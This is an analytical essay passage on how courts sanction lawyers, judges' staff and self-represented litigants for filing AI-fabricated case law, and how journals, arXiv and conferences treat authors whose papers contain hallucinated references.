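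A pattern completer by definition has no aims regarding its reader, so evidence that a model is strategic would show that it is not a pattern completer. Questioning GPT-4 showed that it had some information about which of its titles were real, but a pattern completer could also have that information and not use it when writing.

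## What courts decided about people who file fabricated case law

A lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for what it says, no matter who or what drafted it. Judges therefore ask what the lawyer did and knew, and they rarely need to know why a model invented a case.

### The duty to read a case before citing it

In US federal civil cases, this responsibility comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Whoever signs a filing certifies that they made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that, as far as they know, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims. The rule applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves, and it does not mention AI.

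In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited *Varghese*, an opinion ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law and that relying on one abuses the adversary system. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. A year later, in *Park v. Kim*, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, said that lawyers must, at a minimum, "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of," their authorities. Judge Katherine Polk Failla quoted that passage in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026).

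Citing a case implies that the lawyer has read it, and *Park* makes reading it a legal duty. A lawyer who cites an unread case breaches that duty even if the case is real and relevant, though nobody is likely to find out.

Courts disagree about whether AI calls for new rules. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, once proposed requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) recounts that many of the 13 public comments called this unnecessary because lawyers already had to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's court rules, by contrast, will require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and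 that they have cited them accurately.

Sanctions under Rule 11 are discretionary, so a court can find a violation without penalizing the lawyer. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 decision in a defamation suit brought by a video-game journalist, a lawyer admitted that he had used AI to find cases and filed them unchecked. One did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) reports that Judge Margo Brodie found a clear violation of the rule but imposed no sanction. A magistrate judge had already warned the lawyer about future errors.

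### Carelessness and bad faith

When the opposing party asks for sanctions under Rule 11, courts usually consider whether the filing was *objectively unreasonable*, meaning that a competent lawyer would not have filed it. An honest belief that a case exists is no defence if looking it up would have shown that it doesn't. When a judge acts without a party's motion, federal courts in New York require *subjective bad faith*, such as knowing that a filing is false or deliberately avoiding finding out.

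A party that wants Rule 11 sanctions must first send its motion to the other side and wait 21 days, during which the other side can avoid sanctions by withdrawing the challenged filing. A lawyer has no such opportunity when a judge acts without a motion, so the Second Circuit required a more culpable state of mind for sanctions in those cases in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003). Failla draws two more reasons for caution from earlier decisions. The judge may be accuser, fact-finder and sentencer at once, and a lower standard could discourage lawyers from arguing boldly for their clients.

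The worry that sanctions will discourage bold argument has little force here, since no client benefits from a lawyer's freedom to cite invented cases. The argument that lawyers lack a protection when a judge considers sanctions without a motion is stronger, but not every appeals court accepts it. In *Young v. City of Providence* (2005), the First Circuit declined to require bad faith in that situation.

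Lawyers seldom admit to bad faith, so judges usually infer it. They can find it when a lawyer knowingly makes a false statement or claims knowledge he lacks. They can also find it through *conscious avoidance*, which means knowing that something is highly probable and deliberately not confirming it. In *Mata*, Judge Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would only have been objectively unreasonable, but the lawyer knew facts that made it highly probable that the cases did not exist, and he avoided confirming this.

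The two tests can lead to different results for the lawyer in the earlier test cases, who files a chatbot's citation honestly believing that the case exists. He fails the objective test because trying to read the case would have exposed the problem. Whether he acted in bad faith depends on how much he knew about the risk, and in early 2023 he might plausibly have known nothing. Three years later, Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, it no longer is. This makes conscious avoidance easier to infer, but it also makes the two tests more alike, because a judge who assumes that every lawyer knows about hallucinations is close to punishing this lawyer for what he should have known.

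A lack of deceptive intent can reduce the penalty, but it does not excuse the filing. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a lawyer named Mayeaux admitted that he had not fully checked his citations and asked for a sanction of $1,000, partly because he had "acted without deceptive intent". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* describes a lawyer, Amarsingh, whose appeal brief contained seven cases that ChatGPT had invented. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit sanctioned her even though she said that she had not meant to misrepresent the law.

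### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Flycatcher, a toy company, sued a group of online sellers for trademark infringement and unfair competition. Steven Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue, and filed a brief in June 2025 asking the court to dismiss the case. Two days later, Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least thirteen of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them.

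MacMull asked Feldman to withdraw the brief and explain the errors to the court within one day. This offered him much the same chance as the 21-day period, but with less time. Feldman replied that he had lost access to the database where he had found some of the cases and was "unable to verify certain citations". He asked MacMull to check his corrected brief and falsely said he had already told the court about the problem. MacMull reported the errors himself, and Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not sanction him.

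Feldman's response attributed a sentence to *Mata* that does not appear in the opinion. Failla searched for the sentence on Google and found it in an article about the case on a law firm's website. Feldman argued that his errors were inadvertent and came from "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms rather than intentional misconduct". In a July order in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Failla (2025) wrote that the errors could not have been inadvertent, because he had a duty to verify his cases and had not done so. She called this a series of deliberate choices.

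People who have a duty to check citations may fail to do so because they forget or run out of time, so a failure to check isn't always deliberate. Only the later evidence showed that Feldman's failures were deliberate.

In August, while waiting for a hearing on the first brief, he submitted another that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, a case that does not exist. The volume and page he gave for the appeal belong to a criminal case, and those for the trial decision belong to a dispute about pet-shop regulations. He had meant to cite a real New York decision with a similar name, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter. He called the mistake a clerical error and sent the court a screenshot of search results to show that the case existed, but the screenshot showed a third *Himmelstein* case, about credit reporting.

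At the hearing, Failla put Feldman under oath and asked how a quarter of the cases he cited could be nonexistent. He corrected her, saying it was "Fourteen out of 60". He said he had found cases through Google and run the brief through three rounds of AI review, but admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used the legal databases at a bar association library but said he had no time to go.

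Failla found that he had acted in bad faith because he knew, or was aware of a high probability, that using AI in this way would produce false citations. The evidence is strong for the two later filings, since MacMull and the court had both warned him. The finding also covers the first brief, which he filed before any warning. The best evidence for that brief is his own account of his methods. He told MacMull that he could not verify some of the citations, and at the hearing he described the shortcomings of his tools. Failla added that he would have violated Rule 11 even if she believed his whole story, because he had cited cases without reading them.

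She then considered whether to end the case against his client, which courts do only in extreme circumstances. She weighed five factors:

- whether the misconduct was in bad faith
- how much it harmed others
- whether it formed a pattern
- whether the lawyer corrected it
- whether it was likely to happen again

All five counted against Feldman, and the judge gave particular weight to the pattern. In February 2026 she struck Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on its defence. The court will assess damages after it deals with the other defendants.

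Feldman also had to pay MacMull for the time he spent on the errors. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that MacMull sought $43,086.59, based on $575 an hour. In October, Failla awarded $38,877.59 after cutting the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. These figures imply that MacMull claimed about 73 hours. *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Failla noted Feldman had given the lawyers "the runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

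### Why the model's intent made no difference

Feldman submitted false cases to the court without reading them, and Failla had to judge only that conduct. Feldman's defence assumed that the cases came either from the model or from his own misconduct, but hallucination explains only how they got into his draft.

Feldman had a duty to read the cases, and he refused to check them after several warnings. That would have been just as bad whether an expert had proved that the model invented the cases to mislead him or that it was only completing a pattern. The debate about whether a model deceives therefore has almost no effect on a case like this one.

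The model's reliability is more relevant. A lawyer who knows that a tool invents cases in a quarter of its answers is aware of a high probability of error. Failing to check a tool that invents one case in 100,000 would still breach *Park*, but it would be much weaker evidence of bad faith. The commercial legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested made errors far more often than that, although not all of the errors were invented cases.

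### What lawyers say after they are caught

The explanations people give courts have often made things worse. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer named Heather Hersh was appealing a sanctions order against a colleague. Judge Elrod lists 16 invented quotations in Hersh's reply brief and five serious misstatements of law or fact. Hersh attributed 15 of the quotations to real decisions and one to the opposing side's brief, so she cited no fake cases. Elrod observes that invented quotations from real cases have become common and are harder to recognise than fake cases.

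Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges checked the summaries on the websites she named and did not find the quotations. When they asked her directly, she admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court did not believe her and ordered her to pay $2,500, adding that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank.

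The Fifth Circuit relied on an appellate rule against "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and on its inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, not on Rule 11, which governs trial courts. Elrod found that Hersh had checked nothing and had then misled the court about it. Unlike Failla, Elrod made no separate finding about what Hersh knew when she filed the brief.

Tricia Lindsay, the lawyer in *Jimenez-Fogarty*, also had to pay $2,500. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes her sworn statement that she manually cross-checks citations against legal databases and confirms that they support her points. Magistrate Judge Gorenstein said this was obviously false here, because checking any of the fabricated citations would have immediately shown that it was fake. He considered her false account of her methods stronger evidence about her honesty than the citations themselves.

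English judges have made a similar distinction under different rules. In *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court heard two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a housing claim and denied using AI. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

The judges considered whether to start proceedings for contempt of court, which requires a culpable state of mind. They reasoned that the barrister had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be serious enough for contempt proceedings. They did not start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about her supervision, but they referred her to her regulator. The solicitor had not known that the cases were false, so the judges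 did not consider contempt justified. They referred him to his regulator as well, because a lawyer should not rely on a client's legal research without checking it.

### Supervisors, local counsel and people without a lawyer

Courts can sanction lawyers other than the one who used the chatbot. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a July 2025 decision of a federal court in Alabama, a partner at a large firm had added unchecked ChatGPT citations to a colleague's drafts. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded him, the colleague, and the partner who led their practice group, and removed all three from the case. The practice group leader's name was on the motions, but the leader had not checked the citations. Manasco did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and acted reasonably when the problem was discovered.

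In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal court in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers over a motion in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. The drafter, who came from outside the state, had used his firm's AI tool. Judge Kelly Rankin fined him $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear. A supervising lawyer and the *local counsel* (a lawyer admitted in that court, whom outside lawyers often need in order to appear there) each had to pay $1,000. Both had let the drafter add their signatures without reading the motion. A signature under Rule 11 certifies that the signer has made inquiries, and they had made none, although neither had any reason to think the cases were fake.

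National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a long-running New York suit by LiveVideo, whose lawyer let other people file documents under his court login. One filing still contained the line "Here’s a revised and more coherent version of the text". In September 2025, the court imposed a joint financial penalty on the lawyer and the company and restricted further filings. It sanctioned the company again in June 2026, after the company broke that restriction with a flurry of motions, nearly all of which showed signs of AI fabrication.

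People who represent themselves have the same duty as lawyers under Rule 11, but judges usually treat them more gently. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services* (2025), a federal court in Mississippi made a self-represented man pay Amazon's costs of responding to his fabricated citations. Elrod cites the case as a reminder that self-represented people can be sanctioned too. The outcome of *Massetti v. Greenspring Capital Management* (January 2026) is more typical. According to Charlotin, a Florida court recommended no sanctions because the plaintiff had no lawyer, had tried to correct the citations and had dropped the case.

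The leniency toward people who represent themselves is reasonable, since a lawyer has the training and access to recognise an invented case and a tenant in a housing dispute may have neither. But the opposing side spends just as long looking for the case whoever filed it, and may have to pay a lawyer to do so.

### Judges who cited invented cases

Judges and their staff make the same mistake. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking a state law that restricted teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) lists the order's errors, including a nonexistent appeal decision, invented extracts from the law, and statements attributed to people who did not exist. The judge explained that a law clerk had used generative AI and that the draft should never have been issued. But he called the errors "clerical", as Feldman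 had done with *Himmelstein*, and maintained that they did not affect his reasoning.

The Fifth Circuit rejected this explanation in October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, set aside the judge's later injunction, and gave the case to another judge. The panel had reasons for the reassignment beyond the invented citation. It accused the lower court of ignoring and manipulating the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda, and found that an observer might doubt that court's impartiality.

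Dechert also reports that an Oklahoma state judge told a criminal investigator he had used ChatGPT to research an order that cited two nonexistent cases. Charlotin attributes four invented cases to a judge in an Indian decision from January 2026.

Rule 11 applies to papers presented to a court, not to a court's own orders. A losing party has to appeal, and any further action is up to other judges, disciplinary bodies or investigators. An invented case in a judge's order may also do more damage than one in a lawyer's filing, because it already has a court's approval and later lawyers can cite the order as evidence that the case exists. In *Judges On AI*, Matthewman (2026), a federal magistrate judge, recommends vetting how staff use AI, which would address what went wrong in Mississippi.

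### How many decisions there are

Judges and reporters cite Charlotin's database more often than any other source. According to Vaquill, about two-thirds of the decisions the database listed in October 2026 came from the United States. Earlier totals come from older copies of the database, from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* and from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

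| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 | |
| Late January 2026 | 979 | About 3.5 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.3 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The totals count what judges wrote about and Charlotin found. They leave out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge ignored or mentioned only in passing. Charlotin also excludes fake citations with no link to AI and accusations that a court did not accept. Some entries rest on his own judgement. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish that the brief contained hallucinations, but his citation-checking software found at least two. One dispute can also appear more than once. *Future Field Solutions*, for example, has two entries for the same day.

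Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Of the 50 newest entries in the late-January copy, 30 involve people representing themselves, 18 involve lawyers, one involves a judge, and one involves a prosecutor. Only four of the 50 record a fine or an order to pay costs. The entries list only a warning or no sanction for 21 of the 30 self-represented people and 7 of the 18 lawyers. Other lawyers had to take courses, tell their clients about the errors or, in one Georgia case, swear with every filing that they had personally checked all its citations.

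Self-represented litigants are even more common in the Canadian figures. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 Canadian decisions about problematic uses of AI by 4 November, 230 of which involved nonexistent cases. People representing themselves accounted for 83% of the decisions examined, and 77% ended in a warning or no recorded sanction. The chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court said that self-represented litigants now file better-written documents with more fictitious references, which courts have to check one by one.

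Counts of UK cases vary with what they include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in October, counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in published judgments from 2026, including some with AI-written witness statements. In one case, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two oil companies relied on an invented ruling attributed to a real senior judge. A crown prosecutor also relied on an imaginary precedent, which the *Guardian* understood she had taken from an AI answer to an internet search, as quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two High Court judges called her explanation unsatisfactory.

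### How severe sanctions should be

The argument for severe sanctions starts with how small a typical fine is. A $2,500 fine equals a little over four hours of work at MacMull's hourly rate. A lawyer who skips the checking on several briefs could save more time than that, and most invented citations may go unnoticed. Publicity adds to the punishment, because a client who searches for the lawyer's name may find the decision. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Manasco argued that if fines and embarrassment worked, she would not have so many earlier cases to cite, so she removed the lawyers from the case.

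Invented cases also take up other people's time. MacMull claimed about 73 hours, and the Fifth Circuit's judges searched several websites for quotations that were not there. Ordering the offender to pay for this work compensates the people who did it. The National Law Review suggests that such orders may also encourage lawyers to check their opponents' citations, which Failla said courts depend on lawyers to do.

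Default judgment is harder to justify because it punishes the client for the lawyer's conduct. Failla relied on the Supreme Court's rule in *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962) that clients are bound by what their lawyers do. Rule 11, however, forbids fining a represented client for a lawyer's unfounded legal arguments. A default judgment isn't a fine, and Failla also used the court's inherent powers. But Affable could owe far more in damages than any fine would have cost it.

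The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client's remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice. To recover much, the client, Affable, would probably have to prove that it would have done better with a competent lawyer. It would also need someone able to pay. Judge Failla reduced the amount that the lawyer, Feldman, had to pay because of his limited means, and an insurer might refuse to cover conduct a court found to be in bad faith.

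Failla wrote that she had carefully considered whether a lesser sanction would be enough. But her opinion doesn't discuss removing Feldman from the case, which would have stopped his filings without deciding the case against his client. Affable would have had to find another lawyer, and the other parties would have faced more delay. Those burdens seem small compared with losing without a hearing on the merits, unless Affable had known what Feldman was doing and kept him on. Failla made no finding that it had.

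In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the court ordered the lawyer alone to pay $5,000 for the invented citations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. It also ordered the lawyer and his client to pay $2,500 each because the appeal was frivolous. The client had a say in the appeal and had filed several motions himself.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the number of filings

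Sanctions have failed to stop some people. Another court had sanctioned Hersh in 2025, and her firm had promised to reinforce its standards. In *Dixon v. Cartagena*, a July 2026 decision, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Willis noted that courts had repeatedly sanctioned a lawyer named Blackburn for unverified AI citations. He had told one of those courts that he understood that quotation marks must contain a source's exact words. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations"* (2026) reports that in *Dixon* he defended 17 inexact quotations as paraphrases. He also accused the other side of 40 citation errors, at least one of them because his checking software misread which case a quotation came from.

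These lawyers are in the record because they filed fabricated citations again, so their cases don't show how many others became more careful after being fined or reading about someone else's fine. The totals don't show whether sanctions deter false filings either. Charlotin's list had been growing at an increasing rate, but since May 2026 it has grown steadily by about five decisions a day. In Canada, decisions rose from about nine a month in 2025 to nearly 17 a month in the first nine months of 2026. Far more people were using AI by then, and judges and opponents were looking harder for its mistakes, so the number of decisions could have risen even if sanctions prevented many false filings.

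Penalties for lawyers are also unlikely to affect most of the people who file invented cases. Someone who goes to court once, without a lawyer, has probably never heard of *Mata*. A warning on the filing form or from the chatbot might prevent more of these filings than a large fine for somebody else.

A better test would look only at lawyers and check a random sample of their briefs, including those that nobody had challenged. If the share with invented cases fell faster in courts that had recently imposed severe sanctions than in similar courts that had not, deterrence would be the likely explanation. Researchers would need to count false quotations separately, because lawyers who fear sanctions may confirm that each case exists, which takes seconds, without reading it.

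## What publishers and repositories decided about authors

Journals and preprint servers hold authors responsible for every reference in their papers, including any that a chatbot wrote, much as courts hold lawyers responsible for the citations in their filings. Editors can reject, correct or retract a paper and refuse the author's future work, but unlike judges, they can't question anyone under oath.

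### Why the named authors answer for the references

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, ruled out AI authors within three months of ChatGPT's release. COPE (2023) reasoned that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper, so the human authors are fully responsible for it, including the parts the tool produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) gives the same reason in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, which also makes humans responsible for giving full citations for quoted material. According to ICMJE (2026), the committee added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026, with principles for authors, reviewers and editors.

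The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) disputes COPE's position, which he takes to be that authors must be answerable for their papers. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, he agrees that an AI system cannot be answerable, but argues that the sciences don't require this of human authors either, because many papers combine the work of specialists who could not defend one another's contributions. He thinks that keeping responsibility as a criterion in order to exclude AI would require substantial changes to how authorship works now.

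His objection is weaker for references than for methods, because a clinician who can't defend her colleague's statistics can still check that a cited paper exists.

The medical editors' rules already allow for specialisation, so an author doesn't have to check everything herself. To be "accountable for all aspects of the work", she has to make sure that questions about any part of it are investigated and resolved. She should also know which co-author is responsible for which part, and have confidence in their integrity.

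### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv asks more of each author. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, set out its penalty for unchecked AI output in a series of posts on X. Research Information quotes him as saying that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all its contents, however the authors generated them. If an AI tool introduces plagiarism, mistakes or incorrect references, the authors are responsible for those too.

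arXiv applies the penalty when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model wrote. Dietterich's examples were hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to revise a summary or a reminder to replace a table's made-up data with real numbers. arXiv does not prohibit authors from using AI.

The authors lose the right to submit to arXiv for a year. After that, they can submit only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. This second requirement has no announced end date and could be the heavier one, because researchers use arXiv largely to share work before peer review. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, also points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that having a paper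 on arXiv can itself confer status in computer science.

That article describes the ban as covering any errors, plagiarism or misleading content from language models. In Dietterich's posts, authors are responsible for all of these, but the ban requires evidence that they didn't check the model's output. Authors who checked the text carefully and missed an error would presumably not be banned.

arXiv's rule, like a lawyer's duty to read a case, is about checking, so arXiv does not have to decide what the author or the model intended. Failing to check is enough to break the rule, but arXiv needs strong proof of that failure.

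### From one unchecked reference to the whole paper

Dietterich justified the penalty by saying that if the authors clearly didn't check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Stephen Vainker, a critic of AI-written papers in education research, argues more cautiously in *Five articles with fake references found in the British Educational Research Journal* that authors who haven't checked their own references have probably made other obvious mistakes.

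Dietterich's inference is more convincing as a claim about whether readers can trust a paper than as a claim about whether its results are true. A chemist can measure a melting point correctly and then let a chatbot write an introduction that contains a false reference. But her readers won't repeat the measurement, so they rely on her having been careful, and the false reference shows that she put her name to something she hadn't checked.

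Even then it is too strong. Topaz checked the references in his own commentary and still missed an invented one. He told MedPage Today that he was "deeply embarrassed" (reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026). The invented reference did not show that he had skipped the checking, let alone that nothing else in his commentary could be trusted.

An author may also have copied a false reference from somewhere other than a chatbot. Bienz and colleagues acknowledge that authors can pick one up from Google Scholar, but say these authors are still adding unverified information to their papers. That criticism is fair, but it does not meet arXiv's rule, which requires showing that the authors failed to check a language model's output.

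Some references that look false are real. When experts reviewed flags from the PNAS audit, they did not confirm about one in seven, so a repository shouldn't rely on flagging software alone. Leftover chatbot remarks are much better evidence, since they don't come from a database and no author would include them on purpose.

arXiv holds each author responsible for the whole paper, so if one of 20 authors pastes in fabricated references, the ban presumably applies to the other 19 too. Bienz and colleagues worry about the damage to the reputations of co-authors who didn't know about the AI content, but they also recommend that co-authors check the full bibliography before submission. Any of the 20 could do this in an afternoon, so it is reasonable to hold them all partly responsible. It is harder to justify giving them all the same penalty. The judge in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* fined the lawyer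 who drafted the motion more than the two who had not read it, and arXiv could make a similar distinction when authors appeal.

The most serious practical objection is the difficulty of enforcement. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, about twice as many as in a typical month of 2020. Richardson told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references probably reach arXiv every year, and that arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, authors will have little reason to start checking their references.

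Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, supports the ban because she sees paper mills as its main target. But a paper mill's customer who needed only one publication for a job application loses little if barred from submitting another. The ban will probably worry an honest computer scientist with four papers in progress far more. It also works only on authors whom arXiv can identify. In July 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article with invented references after a paper in the journal *Bioethics* exposed it. Leiter (2026), in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*, calls the article a fraud and repeats the observation that its author submitted it from a Yahoo email address.

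### Conferences before and after acceptance

The large machine learning conferences faced the same question a few months before arXiv announced its ban. Bienz and colleagues report that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, found hallucinated citations in 50 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), none of which the peer reviewers had flagged. It later found over 100 in published papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that Cho Kyung-hyun, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, apologised publicly for an affected NeurIPS paper he had co-authored.

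ICLR's organisers treated hallucinated references as a breach of the conference's code of ethics and rejected submissions that contained them. The NeurIPS organisers said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

These positions can be reconciled because they concern papers at different stages. ICLR was dealing with submissions, and authors can correct a rejected submission and send it elsewhere. NeurIPS was dealing with papers it had already accepted, which other researchers might be using. Withdrawing a sound result because of one bad reference in its introduction would hurt those researchers as well as the authors.

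Whether a false reference undermines a finding depends on what the reference is for. A mathematical proof does not depend on the paper's survey of earlier work. But if researchers chose a drug dose because a cited trial had found it safe, and that trial doesn't exist, the false reference affects the study itself. Review articles are the worst case because they consist largely of their sources' findings.

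Requiring authors to disclose their use of AI has done little so far. In the supercomputing proceedings that Bienz and colleagues examined, one paper cited a real source with a link whose ending showed that it came from ChatGPT. Its authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammatical edits. Bienz and colleagues want conferences to define unacceptable citation practices explicitly and penalize them, for example by rejecting papers with fabricated references before review.

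### When a false reference becomes misconduct

A ban or a retraction does not by itself mean that anyone committed research misconduct. The US federal rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, carrying out, reviewing or reporting research, and they exclude honest error. The conduct must also depart significantly from what the research community accepts, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

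An author who invents a reference to support a claim acts intentionally, while Topaz's missed reference was an honest error. Most cases probably fall between the two, with an author who asks a chatbot for references and pastes them in unread. Whether this is misconduct depends largely on recklessness, which roughly means knowing about a risk and ignoring it. In 2026 a researcher can hardly claim not to have heard that chatbots invent references. Judges have used the same reasoning to infer bad faith from a lawyer's failure to check.

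Recklessness alone is not misconduct, however, because the act must also count as fabrication or falsification. Federal policy defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification includes changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. A reference in an introduction is usually neither data nor a result. In a systematic review, the included studies are the data, so an invented study fits the definition of fabrication much better. Resnik and Hosseini argue only that hallucinated citations may constitute misconduct.

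Bienz and colleagues go further, calling the unverified insertion of references to nonexistent works "indistinguishable from falsification", which the professional societies IEEE and ACM both recognise as misconduct. They argue that citations are links in a chain of evidence, and that an invented source breaks the chain whatever the author intended. This is right for readers, who can't tell from an invented reference whether the author was lying or careless. It is less convincing as a standard for punishing people, because an investigator can often tell by looking at drafts and questioning the author. Treating all such cases alike would also make Topaz guilty of falsification, although he had checked.

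*Editors' Introduction* (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026) describes how the journal *Disability Studies Quarterly* found out when and how false citations entered an article. A reader wrote to say that the article cited a paper the reader had never written. The editors checked all 117 footnotes and found five more false citations. The article's history showed that all six had appeared after the first round of peer review. The author confirmed having used AI to generate a list of references to bolster the citations. The author may not have known the sources were invented, but an innocent slip is unlikely, because someone who asks for references to bolster a finished argument has not based the argument on them.

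Business News This Week reports that Topaz and his co-authors want indexing services and research-integrity databases to record fabricated references separately from plagiarism and data falsification. Fabricated references are hard to count in existing records. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Retraction Watch's data since 2023 include 205 retractions by researchers at Korean institutions for problems with AI-generated material and another 316 for citation or sourcing problems. Neither figure counts invented references separately.

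### Retractions, corrections and silence

Journals that find false references have responded in very different ways:

| Paper | Problem with the references | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | At least 9 of 31 nonexistent or wrong | Retraction after about six months |
| Article in *Disability Studies Quarterly* | 6 false citations in 117 footnotes | Retraction |
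| Korean study of China's space industry | Errors in 17 of about 40 | Retraction and a three-year publication ban |
| Korean study in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* | 11 invented | Withdrawal by the authors |
| Papers by the editor-in-chief of *Biology of Sport* | Some nonexistent | Corrections promised |
| Article in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* | 5 of 17 apparently nonexistent | Editor's note, then no update for a year |

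The number of false references doesn't explain these differences, since *DARU*'s article had a much larger share of them than the one in *Disability Studies Quarterly*. Who is in a position to act seems to matter more. Springer Nature publishes *DARU*, which belongs to a university in Tehran. The journal's editor-in-chief, Mohammad Abdollahi, is also the article's last author. He told Retraction Watch in November 2025 that the two authors who last edited the paper had used ChatGPT to make sure the references had no mistakes. The journal had by then added a note saying it would take appropriate action. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) found no further update a year later.

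In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom written by its own editors. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that the editorial paraphrased a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but attributed the passage to a nonexistent paper by Brendan Cantwell, a real researcher. Evidence for the claim may therefore have existed, but no reader could have found it from the reference.

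The publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated and asked the authors for details that would verify the editorial's references, but their answers did not resolve its concerns. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher retracted the editorial on 12 November. It did not have to prove that anyone had used AI or meant to mislead, because the authors could not show that their references were valid.

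*Biology of Sport* chose to issue corrections. Its editor-in-chief, Piotr Zmijewski, denied using AI and promised to correct the references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. A correction is enough when authors can name the real paper they had in mind, but if they have to find a new paper to support the claim, the correction hides that they originally had no source for it.

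Publishers can also retract such papers for failures of peer review. Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic* (2026) reports that Wiley was retracting 19 articles from journals of the British Educational Research Association, nine months after Vainker first complained publicly about AI-written papers in them. This was the stated reason, and it puts part of the responsibility on the journals.

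Retractions are still rare. When Topaz's group completed its PNAS audit, journals had retracted only 2 of the 619 affected papers. Editors hadn't necessarily reviewed the other 617. Many probably didn't know about the false references, and some of the papers were only weeks old. A few flags were mistaken, and a single false reference may call for a correction rather than a retraction, but the figure doesn't include corrections. Even so, the backlog must be large, since the group estimates that about 8,500 papers in these fields contain at least one fabricated reference.

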